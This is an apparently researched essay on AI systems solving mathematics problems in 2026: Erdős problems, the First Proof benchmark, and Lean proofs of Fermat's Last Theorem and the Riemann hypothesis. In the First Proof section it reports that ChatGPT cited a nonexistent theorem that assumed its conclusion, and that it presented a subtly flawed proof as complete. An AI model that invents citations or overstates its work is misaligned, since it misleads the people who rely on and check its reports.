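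Bloom could require a Lean proof with every submission, which would at least keep out wrong arguments. By October, 313 of the 576 solved problems (54%) had a solution in Lean, as did five that the database still listed as unsolved. But a formal proof can be enormous. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the 18-page disproof of the unit distance conjecture grew to 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it used a deep theorem that nobody had formalised.

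During a freeze, as the problems that AI could solve ran out, fewer new solutions would arrive each month and volunteers could catch up with the queue, provided they stayed interested. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI can do it. Tao has also stepped away from the forum to get on with his own work.

### Missing failures and uneven problems

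The depletion curve depends on how many attempts people make, but people seldom report their failures, as Tao has complained. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented ten results, some of them on Erdős problems, and OpenAI said each cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. In its October release OpenAI did give the total number of problems attempted, and the success rate of 9% was far below the 45% that Leech and colleagues cite from an earlier announcement. Left to Solve has started a public "graveyard" of failed attempts, which could eventually make such comparisons easier.

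Even the successes are hard to count. In May 2026 a second DeepMind team announced that its agent had solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine formal statements came from seven problems, because some problems had several parts or variants, and that the agent had unambiguously settled only four.

The problems also differ enormously in difficulty, so a month with ten easy solutions looks better in the database than a month with one historic result. Bloom writes that many of the problems AI solved were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He estimated that by August 2026 AI had solved only three to five problems of the calibre of the 68 he picked for the benchmark.

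Most of the list comes from number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other areas. Many of the questions are short enough to paste into a chat window, and Bloom has clarified their wording. In a field whose open questions take pages of definitions to state, a fixed model might run out of solvable problems much sooner, or people might take much longer to find out which ones it can solve.

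## First Proof: testing dated models on unpublished research problems

The Erdős problems are public, so a model may have seen part of a solution in training, and people mostly report the attempts that succeed. The First Proof project avoids both difficulties. Each batch has ten questions that mathematicians have solved in their own research without posting the solutions. Since the second batch, the organisers have graded every answer and published the failures along with the successes. Each batch is also dated, so its results show what models could do at a known time.

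The project ran three batches in 2026. The human proofs could be at most five pages long in February, eight in June and twelve in October.

### The February batch

For the first batch, which was an informal experiment, eleven mathematicians posted ten lemmas, or intermediate results, from papers they had written but not yet released, and gave AI companies and anyone else a week to prove them. The mathematicians had already tried the best public models, which proved two (Howlett, 2026, *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*). During the week, amateurs and professionals built scaffolds in which several models looked for each other's mistakes, but these solved only one more. OpenAI then posted five proofs that appeared correct. Google DeepMind's agent, Aletheia, seemed to have six, though experts disagreed about one. Together, the companies had solved as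 many as eight problems at least in part.

Daniel Litt, who had no direct part in the project, told Howlett that the performance "was higher than I expected". His surprise suggests that even informed observers can misjudge what a frozen generation of models can do, since the models existed before the test and Litt follows the subject closely enough to write essays about it. The systems outsiders could see solved two or three problems out of ten, which would have led almost anyone to guess too low.

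Nobody could tell how much of the companies' lead came from better models, because the companies may also have had better scaffolds or help from mathematicians. Google said people had not intervened, but First Proof had no way to check. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, the introduction to a guest post by team member Kolda calls human input "strictly against the rules" and quotes a report that several entries seemed to come from weeklong dialogues with a model. Some solutions were also nearly impossible to check, according to Harvard FAS. Litt said the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" along with the correct proofs.

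### Stricter rules in June

For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves. They accepted only models publicly available on 28 May 2026, or scaffolds built on them, and turned down offers to test the companies' most advanced internal models. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer, with no further human input.

According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), contributors could show their problems to an AI system only through a service that stored no data, to keep the answers secret. In late April they used it to try GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. None solved any of the ten problems in the final set. The organisers dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, so the test was somewhat harder for AI than an unfiltered set of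 lemmas would have been.

Thirty experts served as referees and met at Harvard for two days. Two or three of them read each solution. Solutions were labeled with animal names, such as Ocelot or Badger, instead of the systems' names. The editors then rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass. An error was minor if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone checking the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated lower than "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations.

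The table gives the verdicts, along with the contributors' accounts of how hard each problem was for people.

| Problem | Human effort | ProofCouncil | UCLA scaffold | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Princeton's Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Several days | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Perhaps years without a related proof | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
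| 3. Discrete probability | Hard to judge | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Two weeks, a third of working time | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Random differential equations | 4–5 weeks | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | 4–5 months | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | A few hours | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
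| 8. Tropical geometry | Suits an advanced graduate student | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Short once one knows the trick | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | 2–3 weeks for a strong graduate student | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| **Passes** | | **6** | **5** | **5** | **1** |
| **Computing cost** | | **$3,186** | **$4,799** | **$117** | **$1,014** |

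How long a problem had taken mathematicians was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. Problem 6 had taken two mathematicians several months, and ChatGPT solved it for $11. No system came close to solving Problem 4, which had taken a few days' worth of work, although ProofCouncil spent $951 on it, the most any system spent on one problem.

The UCLA scaffold is a better test than ProofCouncil of what a scaffold adds, because it used only ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model that OpenAI entered with a single prompt. It cost 41 times as much as OpenAI's entry and passed the same five problems. It got further on problem 8 and less far on problem 10. One run on ten problems can't show that scaffolds are useless, but it does show that adding one to a fixed model doesn't guarantee more proofs.

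### Correct, subtly wrong and invented proofs

Problem 5 concerns a quantity that varies along a line, like the height of a string fixed at both ends. Random noise shakes the string everywhere, and an extra push acts only where its height is exactly zero. The contributors asked whether the string can have more than one invariant measure, a probability distribution of shapes that doesn't change over time. It can't, but the usual methods of proving this fail because the push is so abrupt.

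ProofCouncil first used a recent tool, the stochastic sewing lemma, to bound the accumulated effect of the push. This bound let it compare the string with a simpler one that has no push and whose long-run behaviour is known. Uniqueness then followed from a classical argument. The contributors had used the sewing lemma differently and proved a somewhat weaker intermediate result. ProofCouncil's answer cost $313, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless.

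ChatGPT also presented its answer to the same problem as complete. At the decisive step, it cited a theorem as if it applied to every starting point, but the theorem allows a set of exceptions with probability zero. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble finding this error.

On problem 4, ChatGPT cited a theorem from an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. The supposed theorem was essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove, so the rest of the proof was trivial. All three referees noticed, but a reader who didn't look up the reference could have mistaken it for a short, elegant proof.

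A pass could also leave part of a question open. Problem 3 involves independent random variables that each equal 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. For which *p* is every weighted average of them at least *p* with probability at least *p*? At *p* = 0.4, the claim already fails for three equal weights. The average reaches 0.4 only if at least two of the variables equal 1, and the chance of that is

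3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352,

which is less than 0.4. ProofCouncil disproved the claim for all *p* between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and proved it for certain fractions, such as 1/*k* for every positive whole number *k*. The contributors themselves had established it only for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and knew of no complete answer. The referees passed ProofCouncil's partial result because it was correct and partly new.

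On problem 2, three systems passed by adapting Richard Schwartz's published proof about paper Möbius bands. ProofCouncil followed parts of it line by line and kept its labels, but didn't cite it. A journal would probably have rejected such a paper immediately. The number of passes therefore measures mathematical correctness and is weak evidence of how many papers were fit to publish.

### What seven out of ten means

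At least one system passed seven of the ten problems. If those ten were a random sample of similar problems, the 95% interval for the true success rate would run from about 40% to 89%. Ten problems are too few to distinguish a tool that fails more often than it succeeds from one that succeeds almost nine times in ten.

The score of seven also combines the results of four systems. A mathematician would have had five correct proofs using only ChatGPT and one using only Momus. (Momus's team says that timeouts or similar faults corrupted at least four of its calls.) Of the 39 submitted solutions, 17 (44%) passed. The other 22 were wrong or badly incomplete, and anyone who ran all four systems would have had to tell them apart from the good ones.

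ProofCouncil might have scored seven on its own. It gave no answer to problem 6 because of repeated errors from OpenAI's servers. Abouzaid and colleagues think it could plausibly have solved that problem, since it did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other one. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* therefore put the best score at "six or seven".

### The cost of an accepted proof

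Computing cost between $8 and $951 per problem, excluding the referees' time. If all thirty referees worked eight hours on each of the two days, they spent 480 hours, or about 12.3 hours per submission. The table below is based on two assumptions: every submission took the same time, and an hour of a referee's work is worth $100.

| System | Computing per accepted proof | Referee time per accepted proof | Total |
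|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | $531 | 18 hours | $2,400 |
| UCLA scaffold | $960 | 25 hours | $3,400 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | $23 | 25 hours | $2,500 |
| Momus | $1,014 | 123 hours | $13,300 |

These figures are rough. Referees can dismiss an obviously bad proof quickly, and they also had to judge novelty and exposition. A mathematician who needs a lemma in her own field may check it faster. Still, checking ChatGPT's proofs cost about a hundred times as much as the computing, so a 16-fold fall in the price of computing would lower the total cost by less than 1%.

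Cheaper computing could help more by making an expensive system affordable. After the same fall in price, ProofCouncil would cost $33 per accepted proof to run, and referees would waste less time on failures because it succeeds more often. If AI capability were frozen, mathematicians would therefore gain more from systems that detect their own failures than from further price cuts on a single prompt.

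The scoring of the October batch rewarded that ability. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a wrong solution could receive a negative score, while a blank or openly partial answer received zero for correctness. Siege, Anthropic's scaffold built on Claude Opus 5.5, left some problems unanswered.

### The October batch

By October, five systems had between them correctly solved all ten new problems. ProofCouncil's nine correct solutions cost $210 each in computing, and GPT-6 Astra's seven cost about $5 each. Thirty referees again met for two days. Under the same assumptions as before, they spent about 14 hours per correct solution from Astra, down from 25 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June. The time per solution fell partly because Astra had a higher success rate and partly because the same number of referees handled more submissions.

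First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. This implies a June score of seven for ProofCouncil, so the organisers seem to have credited it with problem 6. The rise from five to seven for OpenAI's model is small enough to be chance, and the problems were different. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the batches because the scoring rules also changed. Citations were still weak: only four of Astra's ten solutions cited the literature adequately, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's.

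Some researchers have since retried the June problems with new scaffolds. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, built one called Ansatz, which keeps a permanent record of accepted claims, failed approaches and how they depend on each other. They count all ten June problems as passed, including a partial answer to problem 3, compared with four to seven for three other systems. That would be a large gain, but an AI verifier judged the proofs, and some of the results came from continued searches. The human solutions had also been online since 10 June. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which used the June submissions to test automatic proof checkers, blocked First Proof's website and GitHub to keep its agents from finding the referees' reports.

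### What the results imply for a freeze

The October batch is the best available guide to what mathematicians could expect if public models stopped improving at about their present level, because it tested models that anyone could pay for on problems from many fields, and independent experts checked the answers. But each system got only one run, so users with more patience or better prompts might do better with the same models.

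Lemmas like these come up in almost every research project, so mathematicians would keep producing new ones during a freeze, whereas a fixed list such as Erdős's slowly runs out of problems the model can solve. If a frozen model could prove half the lemmas people brought to it, it could keep doing so year after year.

The real share would probably be lower than First Proof's scores, because the organisers chose only problems that already had a short proof. In ordinary research, nobody knows beforehand whether a lemma has a short proof, or even whether it is true. The same Astra model scored 3% on Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 open conjectures, although it also had to write those proofs in Lean. The two scores are far apart, and most of a mathematician's daily questions probably fall in difficulty between a lemma with a known proof and a famous open problem.

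The test also starts after much of the creative work is over. The original paper, *First Proof* (2026), calls the stage it tests the "final and most well-specified stage of math research". In problem 7, for example, Sucharit Sarkar asked whether a certain geometric object, built from ways of pairing up letters in a word, can be continuously shrunk to a point. Sarkar says that the novelty lies in the definition of the object, and that its properties are fairly easy to work out once one understands it. All four systems found that the answer is no, but they received the definition as part of the question.

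Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can find them. The 24-hour limit and the short proofs also exclude projects in which people spend months developing a theory, abandoning plans and deciding what to try next. Problem 4, which none of the systems solved, was only the first of three new steps in an unpublished paper by Guth.

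## Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis: machine-checked proofs and human understanding

First Proof's referees needed about half a day to judge a proof of a few pages. In autumn 2026, AI models produced proofs far too long for any referee to read, and computers confirmed that they were correct. Mathematicians then had to work out what, if anything, they had learned from these proofs. That work could continue for years even if AI capabilities were frozen, because the proofs already exist.

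### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, proved it in the mid-1990s, about 350 years after Fermat wrote it down. In early September 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had rewritten a complete proof in Lean.

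Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human project to formalise the same theorem, describes the result in *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. The model took 11 days and wrote more than 13.4 million lines. Buzzard compiled the code and ran Comparator on it, and it passed. Compiling it takes nearly 20 times as long as compiling all of Mathlib, even on a machine with 96 processor cores.

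Udinmwen (2026) writes in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that people gave the model only limited guidance. The title makes the proof's growth look larger than it was, because the 129 pages rely on many earlier papers that the model also had to formalise, thousands of pages in all.

People supplied all the mathematics. The model followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument, and its version covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, but earlier work covers the rest. Mathematicians only have to rule out 4 and the odd primes, because a solution with any other exponent above 2 would give a solution with one of these. For example, *x*¹⁵ = (*x*³)⁵, so a solution with exponent 15 would give one with exponent 5. Fermat proved the case of exponent 4, and four mathematicians had already formalised the theorem for a class of primes that includes every odd prime below 37.

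Buzzard writes that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the theorem from the formalisation. He was already 99.9% sure the proof was right, and most number theorists were completely sure. He is excited about the method, because a model that can formalise thousands of pages in 11 days could also check papers whose correctness is less certain. Some papers in his field assume results that are "known to the experts" but nobody has written down. During a freeze, the same model could work through this older literature for years, if its owner ran it or let others run it.

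### Certifying a theorem and building a library

Tao distinguishes between formalisation that only certifies that a theorem is true and formalisation that other people can read and reuse. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem mostly just certifies the theorem, while Buzzard's project aims to produce one that people can read and reuse.

Buzzard received £1 million over five years from a British research council. He promised to formalise only a reduction of Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s, so Anthropic's model has formalised more than he planned to. But he also promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to create a document in which people can explore the modern proof. Anthropic's model used an older proof, and Buzzard doubts that the company will add those objects or create the document, so he still has most of his work to do.

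Code written for one proof differs from library code partly in how general it is. The model developed just enough of Barry Mazur's theory to rule out one kind of elliptic curve for primes from 17 upwards. This is enough for Fermat's Last Theorem, but the next project may need Mazur's full results. A library needs general statements, consistent definitions and files that newcomers can navigate.

Each addition to a proof library makes later projects easier. When mathematicians at a workshop formalised the prime number theorem, which is more than a century old, they added its supporting lemmas to Mathlib. Later researchers can use those lemmas indefinitely, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes. During a freeze, expanding the library would be one way to get more from a fixed model. Adamczewski and Bloom's agents sometimes failed because Mathlib lacked a standard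 theorem, and a larger library would prevent some of those failures.

### What the Riemann hypothesis says about primes

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number *n*, about one number in log *n* (again the natural logarithm) is prime. Adding up these chances (strictly, taking the area under the curve 1/log *t*) estimates the number of primes up to *x*. The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the true number can stray from that estimate. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if the hypothesis is true, the error is less than √*x* · log *x* / (8π) for every *x* above about 2,700.

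| *x* | Primes up to *x* | Error in the estimate | Limit under the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 78,498 | about 130 | 550 |
| 1 billion | 50,847,534 | about 1,700 | 26,000 |
| 1 trillion | 37,607,912,018 | about 38,000 | 1,100,000 |

The errors in the table are well within the limit, but only a proof can show that errors stay within it at numbers too large for any computer to reach.

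Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when *s* is greater than 1, and which he extended to complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on (the trivial zeros) and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros lie on the line where the real part of *s* is 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

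Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime estimate, and the wave grows like *x* raised to the zero's real part. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so a zero with real part 0.4 would come with another with real part 0.6. The error therefore grows most slowly when every real part is 1/2.

The generalised Riemann hypothesis extends the claim about the zeta function to Dirichlet L-functions, related functions that describe the primes in evenly spaced sequences. For example, it limits how far primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 can outnumber those that leave 3, up to any given number.

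### The proof of 20 November 2026

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code that proved both the Riemann hypothesis and the generalised Riemann hypothesis. He posted no accompanying paper. The code was about 17.5 million lines long. That was likely more Lean than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge wrote in the note that the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, but he later said that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

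Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge worked with Claude for months and guided it repeatedly. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* article that draws this contrast. Alpöge brought the starting ideas from a simpler problem, and Claude supplied much of the technical expertise, including in areas he didn't know well.

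Earlier in the year, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to settle the hypothesis but had produced a smaller new result in the attempt. The later success may have come from a stronger model, Alpöge's guidance or both. Nobody has repeated the work with a weaker model or without Alpöge's guidance, so we can't tell from it how much an expert could get out of a fixed model.

### What the computers checked

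Dozens of people compiled the code within a day. On 21 November the maintainers of Lean's mathematical library certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), which answers four questions that Buzzard had posed nine days earlier for any AI-written proof in Lean.

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and in number theory had examined it carefully.
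2. Does the code compile? It did, without errors.
3. Does the code prove that exact statement? Two independent tools compared the theorem with a clean copy that relied only on Mathlib, and both found a match.
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean? Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several independent checkers in other programming languages.

Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound. The checkers worked on a plain export of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't have interfered with them. One independent checker, nanoda, checked the full proof in only about 28 minutes, as Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

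The answer to the first question still depends on people reading a few lines. Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis is short:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, the hypothesis is that every complex number *s* at which the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, unless *s* is 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere and so assigns a value at 1.

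A one-character error could have made this formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis worthless. If someone had typed ℂ (the complex numbers) instead of ℕ (the natural numbers), the condition meant to exclude only the trivial zeros would have excluded every complex number, because every complex number can be written as −2(*n* + 1) for some complex *n*. The statement would then have been true only because it covered no numbers, and every checker would have accepted a one-line proof of it.

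There is good reason to trust the real definition. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, published a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib 16 months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have shaped it to suit the proof. The three statements about Dirichlet L-functions came with Alpöge's release and needed closer reading. In two of them, the condition that the real part be strictly greater than 0 excludes the zeros on the line where it equals 0, as Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains. This is correct, because the generalised hypothesis doesn't cover those zeros and the statement would be false if it included them.

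A Lean proof can also be correct while the written proof that accompanies it is wrong. Torres notes that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in October that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result didn't correspond to the written argument. Alpöge's release had no written argument, so it didn't have this problem.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had already spent months on the draft. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within about eight hours of the post. Mathematicians could read Masullo's proof but had reason to doubt it, unlike Alpöge's, which they could trust without being able to read.

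### How the argument works

Half of the proof is hard, and the other half is comparatively familiar. The online atlas *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into 14 components. Its outline is roughly as follows.

1. The proof considers sums over primes and their powers, after subtracting their expected size, so that what remains is the error.
2. It shows that a suitable combination of these errors stays below a ceiling only slightly higher than √*x*. The ceiling holds at every point of certain long stretches, from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2), and there are such stretches as far out as one likes.
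3. Now suppose the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6. It would make the errors swing up and down by about *x*^0.6. At *x* = 10¹⁰⁰ that is about 10⁶⁰, ten billion times the square root. The combination gives every zero a positive weight, so this wave can't cancel out, and on a long enough stretch it would break through the ceiling.
4. No zero can therefore lie to the right of the line. By symmetry none can lie to the left either, apart from the trivial ones.

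Step 2 is the hard half. To establish the ceiling, the proof chains together about √*x* theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. It also needs results from several other large theories. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

### Two weeks of trying to understand it

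Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of the 175,187 files had any comments. Volunteers soon found that the final argument needs just 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools, including whole theories that nobody had formalised before. Hundreds of people began trimming the proof, but Luke Sernau, an Anthropic researcher, overtook them. On 25 November he and his colleagues, working with Claude, posted a complete rewrite in two editions.

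| Version | Lines, including comments |
|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17,500,000 |
| Trimmed by volunteers, 26 November | 13,700,000 |
| Sernau's readable edition | 478,000 |
| Sernau's compact edition | 113,000 |

The compact edition contains about 76,000 lines of actual code. An ordinary computer can build it in one or two hours, while the original takes 21 hours on a powerful machine. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo confirmed the next day that the compact edition proves the same five theorems as the original, as he records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

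A short proof isn't necessarily a clear one. Sernau's readable edition has about four times as much code as the compact one because it is organised for people. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, counted more than 2,000 further changes by 27 November, after the readable edition appeared, but the number of definitions and lemmas that the theorem depends on had fallen by only 1.5%. He thinks another large reduction will take a new idea.

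The written accounts are also incomplete. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide for the original hypothesis, written with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. It derives the hypothesis from a main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 further statements, none of which it fully proves. On 2 December Olga Holtz posted a much shorter derivation, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), which also leaves the central arithmetic bound unproved. Both mathematicians could explain how a bound on primes leads to the hypothesis, but not yet why the bound holds.

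At ten pages a day, reading all 60,000 pages would take more than 16 years. If the new argument takes up 6.6% of the pages, as it does of the code, it would come to about 4,000 pages, or 400 days of reading. Sernau's rewrite should be a good deal shorter. Jay estimates that it corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages, based on a total of 250,000, but the same method gives about 310 if the total is 60,000. Neither number is reliable, since a line of compressed code may take far longer to explain than a line of the original. Still, five days of work with AI made the proof much more approachable, which suggests that models can help people understand proofs as well as produce them.

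### The case that understanding is the product

Thurston's 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, a reply to Jaffe and Quinn, is the best-known argument for putting understanding first. His example was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a long computer calculation. Thurston wrote that the controversy over their proof reflected mathematicians' desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

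Thurston also thought that understanding meant more than being able to follow a proof. He listed several ways to think about the derivative of a function, such as the slope of a curve, a speed, or the best straight-line approximation near a point. These definitions are logically equivalent, but a person who knows only one will miss ideas that the others suggest. A Lean file needs only one definition for the kernel to accept the proof.

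In Tao's terms, generating, verifying and digesting a proof used to be hard to separate, because a mathematician who found a proof usually understood it and could defend it to a referee. The Riemann proof was generated and verified with very little digestion. On the day of its release, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well digested they were: a readable paper on the Euler equations of fluid flow first, a rougher one on the Navier–Stokes equations second, and the Riemann proof last.

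On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, raised this concern publicly in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

The number of famous problems solved used to be a good proxy for progress in mathematics, because anyone who solved one had almost always discovered a new method that other mathematicians could learn from the paper. Once a company can get a solution without mathematicians learning a new method from it, the number becomes a much worse proxy.

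### Replies: abstraction and applications

The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more optimistic. He argues that abstraction will keep results legible even when AI produces them. Mathematicians already routinely use a theorem by knowing its statement, without having read its proof, and Wiles relied on deep theorems by other people. If a long AI-written proof can be divided into parts with clear statements, a reader can follow how the parts fit together and read the details of only those that matter to them.

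The Riemann proof gives this argument some support. Within days, mathematicians had separated the theory-building from the final argument and mapped the main components. But a person, or a model working for people who care about the answer, still has to find the useful abstractions and name them. The original files had almost no explanation, and in proving Erdős problem 1196, GPT-5.4 Pro re-proved Mertens' theorem without naming it.

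Barak also argues that applications need the theorem, whether or not anyone understands it. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those that depend only on the versions Alpöge and Claude proved became unconditional as soon as there was a correct proof.

One example is a test for whether a number is prime, which Gary Miller described in 1976. It tries a list of small numbers in turn. Eric Bach later showed that, if the generalised hypothesis holds, the list for a number *n* can stop at 2(log *n*)², which means at most about 106,000 trials for a 100-digit number. A programmer can now rely on that limit without knowing what a theta lift is. The practical gain is small, though, because faster tests with a negligible chance of error already existed.

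Other applications need the proof's method. In 1967 Christopher Hooley studied fractions such as 1/7 = 0.142857142857…, whose repeating block has six digits, the longest possible for 7. He showed that if a still wider version of the Riemann hypothesis is true, infinitely many primes have the longest possible block. Alpöge and Claude haven't proved that version. Proving it would mean adapting their argument, which is much easier for a person who understands it. A model might also do it alone, but then mathematicians would have a second proof to understand.

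Barak's point about applications is strongest when the answer was in doubt. Nearly all number theorists already believed the Riemann hypothesis and worked as if it were true, so learning that it is true changed their expectations very little. They stood to gain mostly new ideas about primes from a proof, which they will get only by understanding the argument.

### Who will explain a solved problem?

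The first mathematician to solve a famous problem can build a career on it. Someone who later makes the solution clear gets much less credit, even if the explanation is more useful. Until now the first solver usually had to explain a good deal to get the proof accepted, but a Lean certificate removes that pressure.

Tao raised this worry about the Navier–Stokes problem five days before OpenAI announced a solution. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", with some quantity such as the speed becoming infinite in a finite time. Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that the answer would hardly change how engineers or weather forecasters work, because their computer models are already mature, and that the problem's value lay mostly in what people would learn by solving it. He feared that a largely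 AI-generated solution would contaminate the problem "as a source of further advances".

Thurston had seen something similar happen without AI. Early in his career he proved striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Other mathematicians told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field, and students stopped entering it. He thought there was more to discover, but his papers were hard to learn from and people saw little left for them to gain. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching others his way of thinking, and many of them proved theorems of their own.

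AI can weaken the incentive to explain as well as the incentive to prove. Dehaye had spent a few days building what he expected to be a much shorter reading of the Riemann proof when Anthropic's rewrite appeared overnight. He published all his work at once to establish that he had done it independently. He had identified a possible next step, but he writes that it is too big for him to take in competition with the resources others are putting in.

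For now, many people want to understand the Riemann proof. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Jack Thorne explain it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. A famous result will attract explainers even when the reward for explaining is small. The hundreds of less famous results from OpenAI's October release are at greater risk of not being understood, since each may interest only a few specialists. A freeze in AI capability would give people time to catch up, but they would still need a reason to do so, such as journals and hiring committees that reward good explanations.

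### Navier–Stokes: who gets credit and who gets access

The September work on fluids started from an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a flow in stages by repeatedly adding small, rapidly varying ripples. The slower parts of the flow amplify each new set of ripples until it dominates, just as the next stage begins. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University extended this approach with substantial help from AI. They showed that solutions to several fluid equations, including the Euler equations (which leave out internal friction), can blow up under a smooth outside force, as Tao (2026) describes in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*.

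They had spent weeks reworking the AI's arguments into an acceptable form, but outside events forced them to publish far earlier than planned, Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon. They also held back a result on a variant of the Navier–Stokes equations because Lean hadn't finished checking it. Hours after Buckmaster's post, on 8 September, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem itself, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

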